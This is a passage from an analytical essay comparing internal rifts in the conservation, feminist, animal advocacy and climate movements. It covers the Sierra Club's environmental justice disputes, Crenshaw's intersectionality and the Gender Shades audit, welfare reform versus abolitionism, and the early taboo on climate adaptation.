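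The takeover did not happen, but in 1992 the Club hired its first environmental justice organiser. By 2010 it had twelve, most of them people of color, who worked at the request of local communities from Puerto Rico to Flagstaff, Arizona. Their programme had a budget of about $1 million a year, roughly 1% of the $87.4 million the Club took in during 2008. Fischer doubted that the programme would have existed without the letter. But the Club's members and leaders were still mostly white, and the programme had far less money than Fischer had implied in 1992.

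Other recipients described similar changes to High Country News in 2010. NRDC had added environmental justice to its mission statement, and Robert Bullard, a scholar often called the father of the environmental justice movement, praised its work after Hurricane Katrina as a model partnership. The Environmental Defense Fund had sponsored 29 small environmental justice projects since 2004, though its president still thought that SWOP's demand to stop operating had ignored good working relationships. The National Parks Conservation Association started a cultural diversity programme in 1996 and ended it in 2003. None of the nine groups that replied gave a current share of minority staff to compare with the 2% of 1990, so their answers do not show how much control had shifted.

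These changes had not reversed the pattern of pollution either. In 2007 another report for the United Church of Christ, by Bullard and other researchers, found that the unequal burden of hazardous waste on people of color had grown worse over twenty years. Conservation groups do not decide where companies put their waste, so the finding is little evidence of whether their reforms were sincere. But it shows why people living beside a dump might be unimpressed by a new diversity programme in Washington.

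Some objections to the reforms were not about race. Kevin DeLuca, a professor of communication at the University of Utah, told High Country News that spending on urban land left the Sierra Club less money for wild land, and that because the planet was in such danger "humans have to come second". Someone who holds that view will oppose a large environmental justice programme whoever runs it.

In September 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted unanimously to symbolically ban the Sierra Club, NRDC, the National Parks Conservation Association and the Grand Canyon Trust from Hopi land. The groups had helped to close the Mohave Generating Station, a power plant that bought Hopi coal, and the council accused them of depriving the tribe of a market. The president of the Navajo Nation, Joe Shirley Jr., took the same position. The ban is the best test of what hiring Native organisers could achieve, because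 the Sierra Club already had an environmental justice office in Flagstaff whose staff included Robert Tohe, a Navajo organiser. Two months before the ban, the Navajo council had approved a green economy plan that the office had worked on.

The disagreement reading explains this episode better than the exclusion reading. The dispute was about coal revenue, whereas the exclusion reading would have led us to expect less friction after the Club hired local people. Many leaders of the campaign against coal were themselves Hopi or Navajo, so the dispute did not set a united tribe against white outsiders. Settling it would have required a different livelihood for coal communities, which is close to what the activists at Black Lake had asked for in 1976.

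### The Sierra Club since 2020

In July 2020, during the protests that followed the police murder of George Floyd, the Sierra Club acknowledged that its founder, John Muir, had made derogatory comments about Black and Indigenous people, and promised to hire more diverse staff. Its executive director, Michael Brune, left in 2021 after outside consultants found that the Club had tolerated "anger and aggression" from managers. Sierra Club's *NEWS FROM NATIONAL* (2022) credited Dan Chu, the former acting director, with creating a leadership team made up mostly of people of color. In 2023 the Club appointed Ben Jealous, a former head of the civil rights organisation NAACP, as its first Black executive director. These changes in leadership should have narrowed the rift if it had been only about who held the senior posts.

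Conflict over jobs and money followed instead. In April 2023 Jealous announced layoffs and said he had inherited a $40 million annual deficit. In June 2024 more than 90% of the 330 union members who voted said they had no confidence in him, according to Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave*. On 7 June 2025 the board approved a $144 million budget by ten votes to five, and within days the Sierra Club announced about 30 more layoffs, its second round that year, according to the Progressive Workers Union (2025). At the end of the month 117 managers wrote that Jealous had no concrete strategy for resisting the Trump administration's dismantling of environmental protections. The board put him on leave in July and dismissed him in August. Its message to staff, quoted in Inside Climate News' *After Turmoil and No-Confidence Votes, Sierra Club Terminates Ben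 Jealous*, said the dismissal was "for cause", but the board did not publish its reasons.

Jealous says he is a victim of racial retaliation. Aaron Mair, the first Black president of the Club's board, agrees that racism was at work and pointed out that the board itself had voted for the cuts that made Jealous unpopular (Bravender, 2025, *Al Sharpton warns of 'racial implications' in Sierra Club firing*). A long-standing Black volunteer in South Carolina told Amsterdam News (2025) that news of Jealous's appointment had been deliberately kept from members there. Pedro da Silva, a former director at the Sierra Club Foundation, the Club's charitable arm, sued in January 2026. He claims that both organisations hired talented people of color and later used investigations to remove them (Bravender, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses Sierra Club Foundation of ousting Black leaders*). He also says the foundation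 denied him most of the staff and resources it had promised (Associated Press, 2026, *Former Director Sues Sierra Club Foundation*). The foundation rejects his claims, and the Club says race played no role in Jealous's dismissal.

Many who wanted Jealous gone were also people of color. The union's caucus of Black, Indigenous and other staff of color called the racism charge baseless and said it objected to his decisions. One member said the layoffs had hit staff of color disproportionately. Separately, the Club's former chief of staff sued Jealous and the Club in April 2026 for sexual harassment and retaliation. According to Pamela King (2026), the complaint states that the chief of staff's allegations were at least part of the reason for the dismissal. Jealous calls the allegations completely false, and in May he asked the court to throw out the claims against him, arguing that she had filed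 too late.

Another explanation for the Club's decline is that it took on too many causes. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025) endorsed a New York Times investigation that traced the decline to the Club's expansion into racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights when it had plenty of donations. This is a new form of the board member's "social welfare" objection from the early 1990s. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, replied that, contrary to the newspaper's report, the Club had never had 108 people working only on equity, and that equity work helped it build the broad support environmental laws need.

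Blackford also wrote that the Club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. That comparison leaves out 2019, when a capital campaign brought in record donations, so donations may still have fallen steeply since then. Her explanation for the record is more useful, because multi-year gifts counted as income in 2019 had to cover the costs of later years. That would cause deficits whatever the Club's politics, and its tax filings already showed losses in 2020 and 2022, before Jealous arrived. Membership figures can't settle the matter, because the Club has changed how it counts members.

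A shortage of money explains much of the conflict, including the timing of the layoffs and the union's anger, but it doesn't explain who lost influence when money was short. Cheyenne Skye Branscum, the treasurer and the first Native American on the board in 133 years, voted against the 2025 budget and said that colleagues had shut her out of preparing it. One interpretation is that people of color were still excluded, having gained posts at the Sierra Club without secure control over its decisions. The union's complaint fits this interpretation less well, because the manager whose decisions it opposed was Black.

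Blackford, a former president of the Sierra Club, took over as executive director and introduced a new equal opportunity policy. According to the Club's *Board of Directors Election 2026* (2026), its nominating committee chose all seven candidates for the five open seats in that year's board election. Nobody stood by petition, so critics of the Club's direction did not use that route to challenge it.

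The Club's relations with environmental justice activists suffered most over Shiloh, a Black community in Alabama where homes have flooded repeatedly since the state widened and raised a nearby highway. Bullard, who grew up in the county, said that Jealous and the Club had promised in 2024 to support the residents but had not done so. In April 2025 he called for a vote of no confidence, and he later cut his ties with the Club, saying that six months of working with Jealous had destroyed three decades of trust. Timothy Williams, a local pastor, had expected a former NAACP leader to understand the community's situation. He told Inside Climate News that he had started to wonder whether a white community would have faced the same broken promises.

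## Women of color and mainstream feminism

Women of color in the United States have long complained that the main feminist organisations claim to speak for all women but work mostly for white ones. Environmental justice groups made a similar charge against conservationists, who could not fully resolve it by hiring more people of color because part of the dispute was about land and jobs. The longer history of the women's movement also raises the question of whether a rift along demographic lines can be a disagreement about goals as well.

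### The suffrage split of 1869

In 1866, before they divided, campaigners for women's votes and campaigners for Black votes founded a joint organisation, the American Equal Rights Association. Its members included Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony, Lucy Stone, Sojourner Truth and Frederick Douglass, according to the National Park Service's *Why the Women's Rights Movement Split Over the 15th Amendment*. In Little's *How Early Suffragists Left Black Women Out of Their Fight* (2017), the historian Lisa Tetrault says its goal was votes "for both women and African Americans".

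In February 1869 Congress approved the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race but not sex, so Black men would gain the vote and women would not. Stanton and Anthony opposed it. The historian Ellen DuBois's *Reconstruction and the Battle for Women Suffrage* describes Stanton at the association's meeting that May as frustrated, betrayed by male allies and convinced that "educated" women like herself deserved the vote more than men just out of slavery. Douglass replied that Black men needed the vote more urgently because mobs were hanging them from lamp-posts. When someone asked whether that was also true of Black women, he said it was, but because they were Black and not because they were women.

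The split over the amendment did not follow racial lines. Stone, who was white, accepted it, as did Frances Harper, a Black poet and lecturer who would not hold Black men back if the country could deal with only one question at a time. Two years earlier, Truth had warned that if only Black men gained rights, they would become masters over Black women. Black women had a stake in both demands and disagreed about which should come first.

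Stanton and Anthony left to found the National Woman Suffrage Association, which sought a federal amendment. Stone and Julia Ward Howe founded the American Woman Suffrage Association, whose leaders thought state campaigns would be easier to win, as Oberlin College's *Lucy Stone to Antoinette Brown Blackwell* explains. The leaders of both groups were mostly white women who wanted the vote but disagreed about priorities and how to win it.

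The two associations merged in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association. By then the Fifteenth Amendment was twenty years old, and suffragists no longer had to choose whether to support it. The merger held for more than two decades, and the faction that broke away in the 1910s did so over militant tactics.

Black women suffered much of the harm. The merged association wanted white southerners to join, and in 1893 it passed a resolution noting that white women who could read and write outnumbered all Black voters. In 1895 Anthony asked Douglass, a supporter of women's suffrage since 1848, to stay away from the convention in Atlanta. In 1903 the association's board declared that each state branch could follow local custom, which let southern branches exclude Black women. Black women built their own organisations, including the National Association of Colored Women in 1896. The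 Nineteenth Amendment of 1920 gave women the legal right to vote, but southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and intimidation to stop most Black women from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

The suffragists did not invent those barriers, and southern states would probably have raised them whatever the association did. Still, the reunion settled a quarrel among white leaders partly at the expense of people who had no say in its terms. It lasted for decades but widened the rift with those people.

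### What the critics claimed

The Combahee River Collective, a Boston group of Black lesbian socialists, began meeting in 1974 in response to racism among feminists, misogyny in the Black liberation movement and homophobia in both. It was named after an 1863 raid that Harriet Tubman led in South Carolina. The group's *A Black Feminist Statement* (1977) starts from the premise that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking". A Black woman faces racism and sexism at the same time, so a movement that fights one and postpones the other misunderstands her situation.

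The members went on to argue that people should organise around their own oppression. They called this identity politics, apparently the first use of the phrase in its present sense. They did not want to separate from Black men, whom they saw as allies against racism even while they fought them over sexism. They also argued that if Black women were free, everyone else would have to be free too, since their freedom would require the end of every system of oppression. That conclusion is too strong, because Black women could escape racism, sexism and poverty while, say, disabled men still faced discrimination. But the argument explains why the collective did not think its priorities were narrow.

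The writer bell hooks criticized the goal of equality with men. In *Feminist Theory* (1984) she asked which men women wanted to be equal to, since men were not equal to one another. Equality could mean a career for a lawyer's wife, but it meant very little for the wife of a man who swept floors. Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), which helped to revive American feminism, had dealt with the unhappiness of educated housewives. As hooks pointed out, Friedan did not discuss who would mind the children and clean the house once those women went out to work. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that many white women entered the professions largely by shifting this work to poor and minority women.

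This disagreement is about goals. A feminist organisation that wants to open the professions to women and one that wants to raise the pay of cleaners will propose different laws, and the first may succeed in a way that depends on cleaners being paid little. Appointing a Black lawyer to lead the first organisation would not remove the conflict.

### The case against General Motors

Crenshaw's best-known example is a lawsuit by Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women who had lost their jobs at a General Motors car plant in St. Louis. They sued the company and the United Automobile Workers, the union that hosted the Black Lake conference. According to the federal appeals court's ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (Eighth Circuit, 1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. None of the women in its cushion room, where workers made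 car seats and upholstery, was Black. The plant hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

In January 1974 a recession led the company to cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. Under its agreement with the union, it laid off the most recently hired workers first, going back to those hired after 24 May 1968. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

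The women argued that the seniority rule carried forward the effects of General Motors' earlier refusal to hire them. The trial court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not the two combined, which it said would create a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. It rejected the sex claim partly because the company had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work. It then proposed moving the race claim into another lawsuit against the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim.

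Counting only women or only Black workers hides what happened. A count of women includes white women from the cushion room, some of whom could have built up enough seniority to keep their jobs. A count of Black workers includes any Black men the plant had hired before 1968. Only a separate count of Black women shows that the company dismissed almost all of them, because it had shut them out the longest. Crenshaw's term *intersectionality* describes how disadvantages such as race and sex can combine to produce a harm that examining each one alone will miss.

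The case is more complicated than its reputation suggests. The trial judge thought the race claims were viable and wanted another judge to hear them. The appeal court did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning and revived part of the lawsuit. It upheld the rest of the ruling because two new Supreme Court decisions protected ordinary seniority systems even when they prolonged the effects of past discrimination. White women or Black men who challenged the same rule would have faced the same obstacle. In 1980 another appeal court accepted that the Civil Rights Act protects Black women as Black women, so the trial court's view was not settled law nationally.

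Crenshaw therefore drew on more than one ruling. In a case against Hughes Helicopters, a Black woman named Moore tried to use figures showing that the company rarely promoted women. The court ruled that she could not represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and limited her to figures on Black women. Those numbers were so small that two promotions would have brought the company up to the expected level. In a case against the drug maker Travenol, two Black women proved widespread race discrimination at a plant, but the court gave the remedy only to Black women because it thought their interests conflicted with those of Black men.

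Some courts treated Black women as too similar to other women or other Black people to have a claim of their own, and others treated them as too different to represent anyone else. Crenshaw argued that objecting to both was consistent. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from either road, or cars from both, may hit someone. She wrote that requiring Black women to attribute their injuries to either race or sex was like calling an ambulance only after identifying the driver.

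Crenshaw thought feminists and civil rights leaders made the same mistake as the judges. Feminists, for example, described rape law as a way for men to control women's sexuality. Yet some state courts had told juries that Black women, unlike white women, were not presumed to be chaste, and white mobs had used the protection of white women as a pretext for lynching Black men. Some Black people therefore feared that campaigns against rape would undermine the fight against racism. Crenshaw argued that adding Black women to the movement would not help if it kept its old theory, because that theory was based on white women's lives. On this account, exclusion and disagreement can both explain a rift, because leaving people out shapes a movement's goals in ways that give them reason to object even after they are let in.

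### Whose issues get attention

The political scientist Dara Strolovitch, in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, describes a test of whether organisations neglect the worst-off people they represent. She surveyed 286 national organisations that speak for women, people of color or people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at forty of them. Each respondent rated how active the organisation had been on four issues between 1990 and 2000, on a scale from 1 to 5. A women's organisation, for example, answered questions about:

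- Social Security, which affects almost everyone
- violence against women, which can affect any woman
- affirmative action in higher education, which mainly affects women with a college education
- welfare reform, which mainly affects poor women

Most organisations were significantly less active on issues that affected a disadvantaged subgroup than on those that affected better-off members. This held even when the disadvantaged subgroup's issue affected more people, and after Strolovitch controlled for other explanations. Women's and African American organisations both did far more on affirmative action than on the 1996 welfare law. Officers often assumed that another organisation would take up the neglected issue, or that gains won for other members would eventually benefit the subgroup too.

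Economic justice organisations did the same thing. Only 8 of the 66 had done anything about public funding for reproductive health care, and the average score for all 66 was 1.16, the lowest for any type of organisation on any of the 22 issues in the survey. If a score of 1 meant no activity, the eight active organisations averaged only about 2.3. Reproductive rights organisations did somewhat more, but they put much more effort into late-term abortion and insurance coverage, so neither group made poor women who needed publicly funded care a priority.

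The survey relied on officers' own ratings, and officers have a reason to exaggerate their work for the poorest, so the true gap could be wider. The result also depends on how Strolovitch classified the issues. Racial prejudice is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since economic justice organisations neglected women much as women's organisations neglected the poor. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, Strolovitch's summary for general readers, calls the bias unintentional and reports that some organisations reduce it by reserving space on the agenda for disadvantaged subgroups, working closely with local groups and choosing board members from those subgroups. Coalitions helped less than one might expect, because members saved their best efforts for other issues.

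### Reproductive justice

In 1994 twelve Black women who met at a conference in Chicago stopped waiting for the mainstream organisations and wrote their own programme, which they called *reproductive justice*. It covers the right not to have a child, the right to have one, and the right to raise children in safe and healthy conditions. Mainstream organisations such as Planned Parenthood had concentrated on the first right, above all on keeping abortion legal. That was not enough for women who depended on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because Congress had since the 1970s barred Medicaid from paying for most abortions.

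The two programmes had already conflicted over sterilisation. During the 1970s, campaigners found that doctors had sterilised Black, Puerto Rican and Native American women without proper consent, and asked for a 30-day waiting period. Planned Parenthood and the abortion rights organisation NARAL opposed the wait because it would be another obstacle for the many white women who already struggled to persuade doctors to sterilise them. Both sides wanted women to control their own fertility, but a rule that protected some women made sterilisation harder for others to get. The federal government adopted the 30-day wait for sterilisations it funded.

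In 2004 the large organisations planned a March for Freedom of Choice in Washington. SisterSong, a coalition of women of color's groups founded in 1997, pressed for changes before lending its support. The organisers renamed the event the March for Women's Lives and added the Black Women's Health Imperative and the National Latina Institute for Reproductive Health to the lead organisations. Loretta Ross, one of the twelve women of 1994, became a co-director. The organisers changed the agenda and shared control at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the march which mattered more.

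Planned Parenthood eventually moved away from the word "choice", but in 2014 SisterSong's director, Monica Simpson, published an open letter complaining that it had given women of color no credit for arguing against the word first. Resentment remained even after Planned Parenthood had moved closer to its critics' view, which fits the idea that the rift was about exclusion better than the idea that it was about disagreement.

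### The charge of division

The most common objection to the critique is that it divides movements into ever smaller groups. The trial judge in the General Motors case feared a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes, one for every combination of race, sex and other categories. Crenshaw replied that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, since the company they accuse may be hiring white women and Black men. She had found no case in which a court turned them away for that reason. She also argued that the courts themselves created divisions when they refused to let Moore sue on behalf of all women and Travenol's employees sue on behalf of all Black workers.

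Political versions of the charge are harder to answer. According to Crenshaw, many Black people regarded any separate statement of Black women's interests as "dangerously divisive". Some protested against the film *The Color Purple* because its violent Black husband might confirm racist stereotypes. Their fear was reasonable, but acting on it meant that Black women had to keep quiet about violence at home. The director of one economic justice organisation told Strolovitch that liberals could defend causes such as abortion only if they used strong populist economics to persuade white men to "vote their pocketbook". Strolovitch answers that abortion funding is an economic issue for women who cannot afford another child. This gives his organisation a reason to care about the issue, but it does not refute his claim about voters, because her survey measured effort and not success.

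Crenshaw's more ambitious reply is that a movement that starts with the most disadvantaged will help everyone above them. This is sometimes true. Public money for reproductive care, for example, would also help poor white women. The dispute over sterilisation is a counterexample, because the waiting period burdened women who faced no coercion. The opposite strategy, winning gains for better-off women and expecting them to reach the rest, also has a poor record. After women won the vote in 1920, southern Black women waited another 45 years before they could use it.

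### From employment law to face classification

Buolamwini and Gebru brought this way of counting into computer science with *Gender Shades*, their 2018 audit of face-analysis software, whose subtitle includes the phrase "intersectional accuracy disparities". They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. An audit by sex alone or by skin colour alone would have found a problem but understated IBM's highest error rate by more than ten percentage points.

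Buolamwini and Gebru also avoided the problem Moore had faced, that her group was too small for statistics. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that each combination of sex and skin colour had enough faces to compare. Part of AI ethics thus descends from an argument among feminists and civil rights lawyers that was not about machines escaping human control.

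## Animal welfare reformers and animal rights abolitionists

Since the 1990s, animal advocates have argued over whether to campaign for better conditions on farms or only for an end to animal farming. Race and sex seem to explain less of this rift than of the rifts in the conservation and feminist movements. The debate's best-known theorists, Peter Singer, Tom Regan, Gary Francione and Robert Garner, have all been white male professors, yet they disagreed for decades.

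Four professors tell us little about the people who join or work for each side. Researchers who study the dispute have mostly questioned shoppers and meat eaters, so their data cannot show whether abolitionists are poorer, younger or less white than the staff of welfare charities. The difference in status is clearer. According to Francione, the large organisations in the United States and Europe mostly promote welfare. They also negotiate with supermarkets and lobby the European Commission, which makes them the mainstream and the abolitionists the challengers.

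### Ends and means

Francione, a law professor, set out the abolitionist case in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) and later work. It has three steps:

1. Animals should not be anyone's property, so it is wrong to use them even if they do not suffer.
2. Welfare reform entrenches their use. It regulates how owners treat animals without questioning ownership, and it reassures people who eat them.
3. Reform therefore delays abolition, and advocates should promote veganism instead.

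The claim about property is a moral one that no survey could refute, but the claims about entrenchment and delay are empirical, so someone who thinks all animal farming is wrong could still reject them.

Singer disputes Francione's moral claim. As a utilitarian, he judges actions by their effects on well-being, and he holds that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person. On this view, a larger pen is a real gain for the pig inside it, whatever happens to farming later. Singer also disputes the empirical claims. In 2006 he and the campaigner Bruce Friedrich argued that taking small steps for animals makes a society readier to take larger ones.

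Garner, a political scientist, debated Francione in a book they published together in 2010. He thinks animals have a stronger interest in not suffering than in not being used, so some uses could be acceptable. He also denies that property status decides how well the law protects animals. Britain and the United States both treat farm animals as property, but British law protects them better. Francione can answer that the better-protected animals still go to slaughter, which brings the argument back to what the movement's goal should be.

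Many reformers share Francione's goal. He calls them "new welfarists" because they support reform as a route to abolition, and he says this route cannot work. The lawyer Steven Wise replied that their position is inconsistent but not defective, and that abolishing the property status of animals requires the inconsistency. Francione's dispute with these reformers is only about means. A writer in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* conflates means with goals by declaring that "to reform injustice is to prolong injustice". That claim depends on a prediction that farming would end sooner without reform.

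Francione, whose side has less money than the reformers, also restricts who counts as an abolitionist. In *A Short Essay on the Meaning of “New Welfarism”*, on his Abolitionist Approach website, he applies the label “new welfarist” to people who call themselves abolitionists and promote no reforms, but will not criticise groups that do. This makes a truce difficult, because an abolitionist who agrees to one no longer counts as an abolitionist by his definition.

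### Do welfare reforms make people complacent?

The abolitionists' worry resembles *moral hazard*, the fear that preparing for a harm weakens the will to prevent it. This fear also divided climate campaigners. If the abolitionists are right, people who hear about better treatment of hens should become less opposed to farming them.

Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, tested how such information affects the views of 1,520 American adults. Each person read a short article about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the battery cages still in use, or traffic jams. They then answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including questions about banning slaughterhouses and joining a demonstration against factory farming.

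Readers of the cage-free article scored 0.14 points higher than readers of the traffic article, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.35. Because the interval includes zero, the article may have had no effect, but any harmful effect was probably small. Readers of the article on battery cages scored 0.23 points higher than the traffic group, a small but statistically significant difference. Reading about reforms also made people less likely to believe that farmed animals are treated well, the opposite of what Francione expected.

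The experiment gives reformers only modest support. The cage-free article raised support for further welfare measures, such as better housing for pigs, by 0.19 points, but did not significantly raise opposition to farming itself. Reform may therefore build support for more reform without bringing abolition closer. The effect of a single neutral article is also weak evidence about the effect of years of advertising that shows happy hens on the packaging.

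Comments on social media show the same lack of momentum. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* examined 1,617 Facebook comments on cage-free promises by 22 restaurant companies. Only three commenters said the change was enough and the fight was over. The most common complaint, in 369 comments, was that the companies were taking too long. But of 127 people who praised the improvement for hens, only 15 asked for more, and nobody planned to eat fewer eggs or other animal products. Satisfied people have little reason to comment, so the method probably misses some complacency.

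A survey in Flanders in January 2023 supports the abolitionists. Its report, *Animal welfare certified meat is not a stepping stone*, treats diets as three stones in a river: ordinary meat, meat with a welfare label, and vegetarian food. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they would like each diet, depending on what almost everyone else ate. In the model, people move to a new diet if the benefit of everyone moving is greater than the social cost of moving alone:

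- benefit = (new diet, with everyone) − (old diet, with everyone)
- social cost = (new diet, with everyone) − (new diet, alone)

The rating for the new diet with everyone appears in both lines and cancels out, so people switch only if they would rather eat the new diet alone than the old one with others.

Among 117 people who had eaten meat in the previous week, eating ordinary meat with everyone else scored 57 and being the lone vegetarian scored 48. When everyone else ate labelled meat, joining them scored 67 and being the lone vegetarian scored about 52, so the gap widened from 9 points to 15. Among 124 people who ate meat on most days and rated a diet of mostly meat substitutes, the corresponding gap grew from about 1 point to 14. As Francione would predict, labelled meat let people stop short of vegetarianism.

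The survey has serious limits. The label did not exist in Belgium, and respondents had to imagine meat that cost 50% more and involved half the suffering. The group of 124 also left out people who already ate little meat, who are presumably the most likely to give it up.

The biggest difficulty is that a label adds a product to the shelf, whereas a successful cage-free campaign removes one. In a comment on the report, someone who worked for an organisation running such campaigns gave an example with invented prices. If caged eggs at $2 disappear and the cheapest remaining eggs cost $2.60, the extra cost of a $3.50 plant-based substitute falls from $1.50 to $0.90. Shopping experiments that leave cheap products on sale cannot test this effect. In Faunalytics' *The Role Of Humanewashing In Grocery Stores*, for example, a higher price for welfare-certified products made people buy fewer of them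 but the same total amount of animal products, so they must have switched to uncertified ones.

Sales records are closer to real life but harder to interpret. Harris and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Jayson Lusk of supermarket scanner data from San Francisco and Oakland. News coverage of California's ballot measure against battery cages probably raised demand for cage-free and organic eggs and lowered demand for others. Reformers can call that progress, though abolitionists can point out that the shoppers were still buying eggs. *Does Information Change Consumer Beliefs and Valuation of Cage‐Free Egg Systems?* (Britwum, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) found that consumers overestimated the welfare benefits of cage-free eggs until they received factual information. This gives some support to Francione's view that reforms reassure people more than they should.

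Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a September 2025 review, concludes that reforms have a negligible or slightly positive effect on public attitudes. It relies partly on the Harris experiment and the Facebook comments, so it adds little independent evidence. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether reform delays abolition. They suggest that a large, quick backlash is unlikely, but they offer little evidence that reform leads people towards veganism.

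### The cage-free campaigns

Cage-free campaigns are the reformers' main achievement. Advocates ask a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens and threaten it with bad publicity if it refuses. By September 2025, companies had made more than 2,750 cage-free commitments worldwide and fulfilled about 1,400 of them, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that 48% of American laying hens were cage-free in May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier.

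The campaigns do not deserve all the credit. Eleven US states have passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, and some companies may have promised only what the law was about to require. But the campaigns may have helped bring about the laws, as several leaders of the movement believe.

Success rates for cage-free pledges depend on which pledges one counts. In August 2025, Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges due by 2024. Another 1,116 pledges were due by the end of 2025. A few months before that deadline, companies had fulfilled 16% of them and were not reporting any progress on 58%. Both success rates count commitments, so a small café chain's pledge can count as much as a supermarket group's.

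Some companies have since retreated. Unilever, which the 2025 report had praised, said it would end its commitment to 100% cage-free eggs worldwide, according to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release on LiveNews.co.nz. It had reached 100% in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7%. The American grocer Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, as Humane World for Animals complained in *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Companies can drop voluntary promises when attention moves elsewhere, so campaigners have to keep up the pressure.

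European law gives a longer test of whether reform makes the public complacent. The EU banned bare battery cages from 2012 but still allowed "enriched" ones. That reform does not seem to have satisfied the public, since nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against all cages, part of a campaign that Compassion in World Farming launched in 2018. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission should have given the petitioners a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reported.

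The pace of change is less encouraging for reformers. *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (FarmingUK, 2026) describes a leaked plan that would give farmers twelve years to change. Hens might then leave enriched cages 28 years after the ban on bare ones, and people would still be eating their eggs. An abolitionist could fairly ask what advocates would have achieved by putting the same effort into promoting veganism, but nobody has made that comparison.

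### Money

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, began funding corporate cage-free campaigns in 2016. A commenter on *Cage free in the US*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed after five minutes' thought that effective altruist funding was more than 85% responsible for the global shift to cage-free. The commenter credited most of the strategy to The Humane League, an animal charity, and recalled that other advocates were not very enthusiastic about cage-free work at the time. Apart from the percentage, the account suggests that the foundation enlarged a tactic that might otherwise have stayed small.

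The funders could shift the movement towards reform without opposing abolition. A donor who wants to know how many animals each dollar helps can count hens moved out of cages, but nobody can measure how much sooner a speech about animals as property will end animal farming. Animal Charity Evaluators warns that corporate campaigns may look more effective than other work partly because they are easier to measure. It also lists diverting money from more fundamental change as a risk of reform.

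It is unclear how much abolitionist groups received in the same years, so the size of the shift is also unclear. Its direction fits the exclusion reading, because funders influenced which theory of change grew. But the foundation cannot have caused the rift, because Francione had already published his argument in the 1990s. A grant to abolitionists also would not change anyone's view of whether farming animals painlessly is wrong.

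### Coexistence

The two camps have not reconciled or merged their organisations. Francione tells abolitionists not to stay silent about reform groups, which discourages even informal cooperation. The reformers won most of their cage-free promises without the abolitionists' support. Since they do not need that support to bargain with supermarkets, they have little reason to seek a settlement.

Another dispute broke out in January 2026, this time among groups that Francione would probably call new welfarist. FarmKind, a charity that raises donations for farmed animals, launched a campaign called "Forget Veganuary". Veganuary is a charity that asks people to try a vegan diet each January. FarmKind told people they could keep eating meat and donate to offset the harm. According to Protein Production Technology, FarmKind had hired Veganuary's former head of communications, Toni Vernelli, who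 had come to think that asking people to stop eating meat put off potential supporters.

FarmKind's founders are vegans, so the argument was about tactics, between people who would mostly welcome the same future. Newspapers nonetheless ran headlines about a vegan champion who had quit to promote meat. Veganuary said in a statement under *ClimateDoc's Shortform* that it had known of the campaign in advance but had no part in shaping it. FarmKind later apologised to Veganuary's staff. In the discussion of *Reflections on FarmKind's January media campaign*, someone replying on Veganuary's side accepted the apology and said that the two charities would keep working together to review what had happened.

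The sociologist Corey Lee Wrenn faults both charities in *We need veganism not charity*, arguing that professional animal charities, including Veganuary, have come to care more about their own growth than about veganism. An apology from one such charity to another does not address that complaint.

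## The taboo on climate adaptation

Animal rights abolitionists fear that kinder farming will make people content with farming. Climate campaigners once had a similar fear about *adaptation*, which means preparing for a changing climate, for example by building sea walls or moving people off flood plains. They wanted governments to concentrate on *mitigation*, which means cutting the emissions that cause warming. For roughly fifteen years after 1990, many scientists, diplomats and environmental organisations treated talk of adaptation as a kind of surrender. Most people on both sides wanted lower emissions, so they were largely arguing about whether attention to one goal takes support away from another. The same factual question divides AI safety and AI ethics.

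### How adaptation became a taboo

In 1990 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that the climate responds slowly to emissions, so the world might already be committed to some change. Two years later Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, wrote in *Earth in the Balance* that believing people could adapt to almost anything was a "kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". The geographer Ian Burton took up adaptation research in the 1990s. In *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming* (Ostrander, 2022), he recalled, half joking, that researchers who worked on emissions told him he was undermining their case and called him "the enemy".

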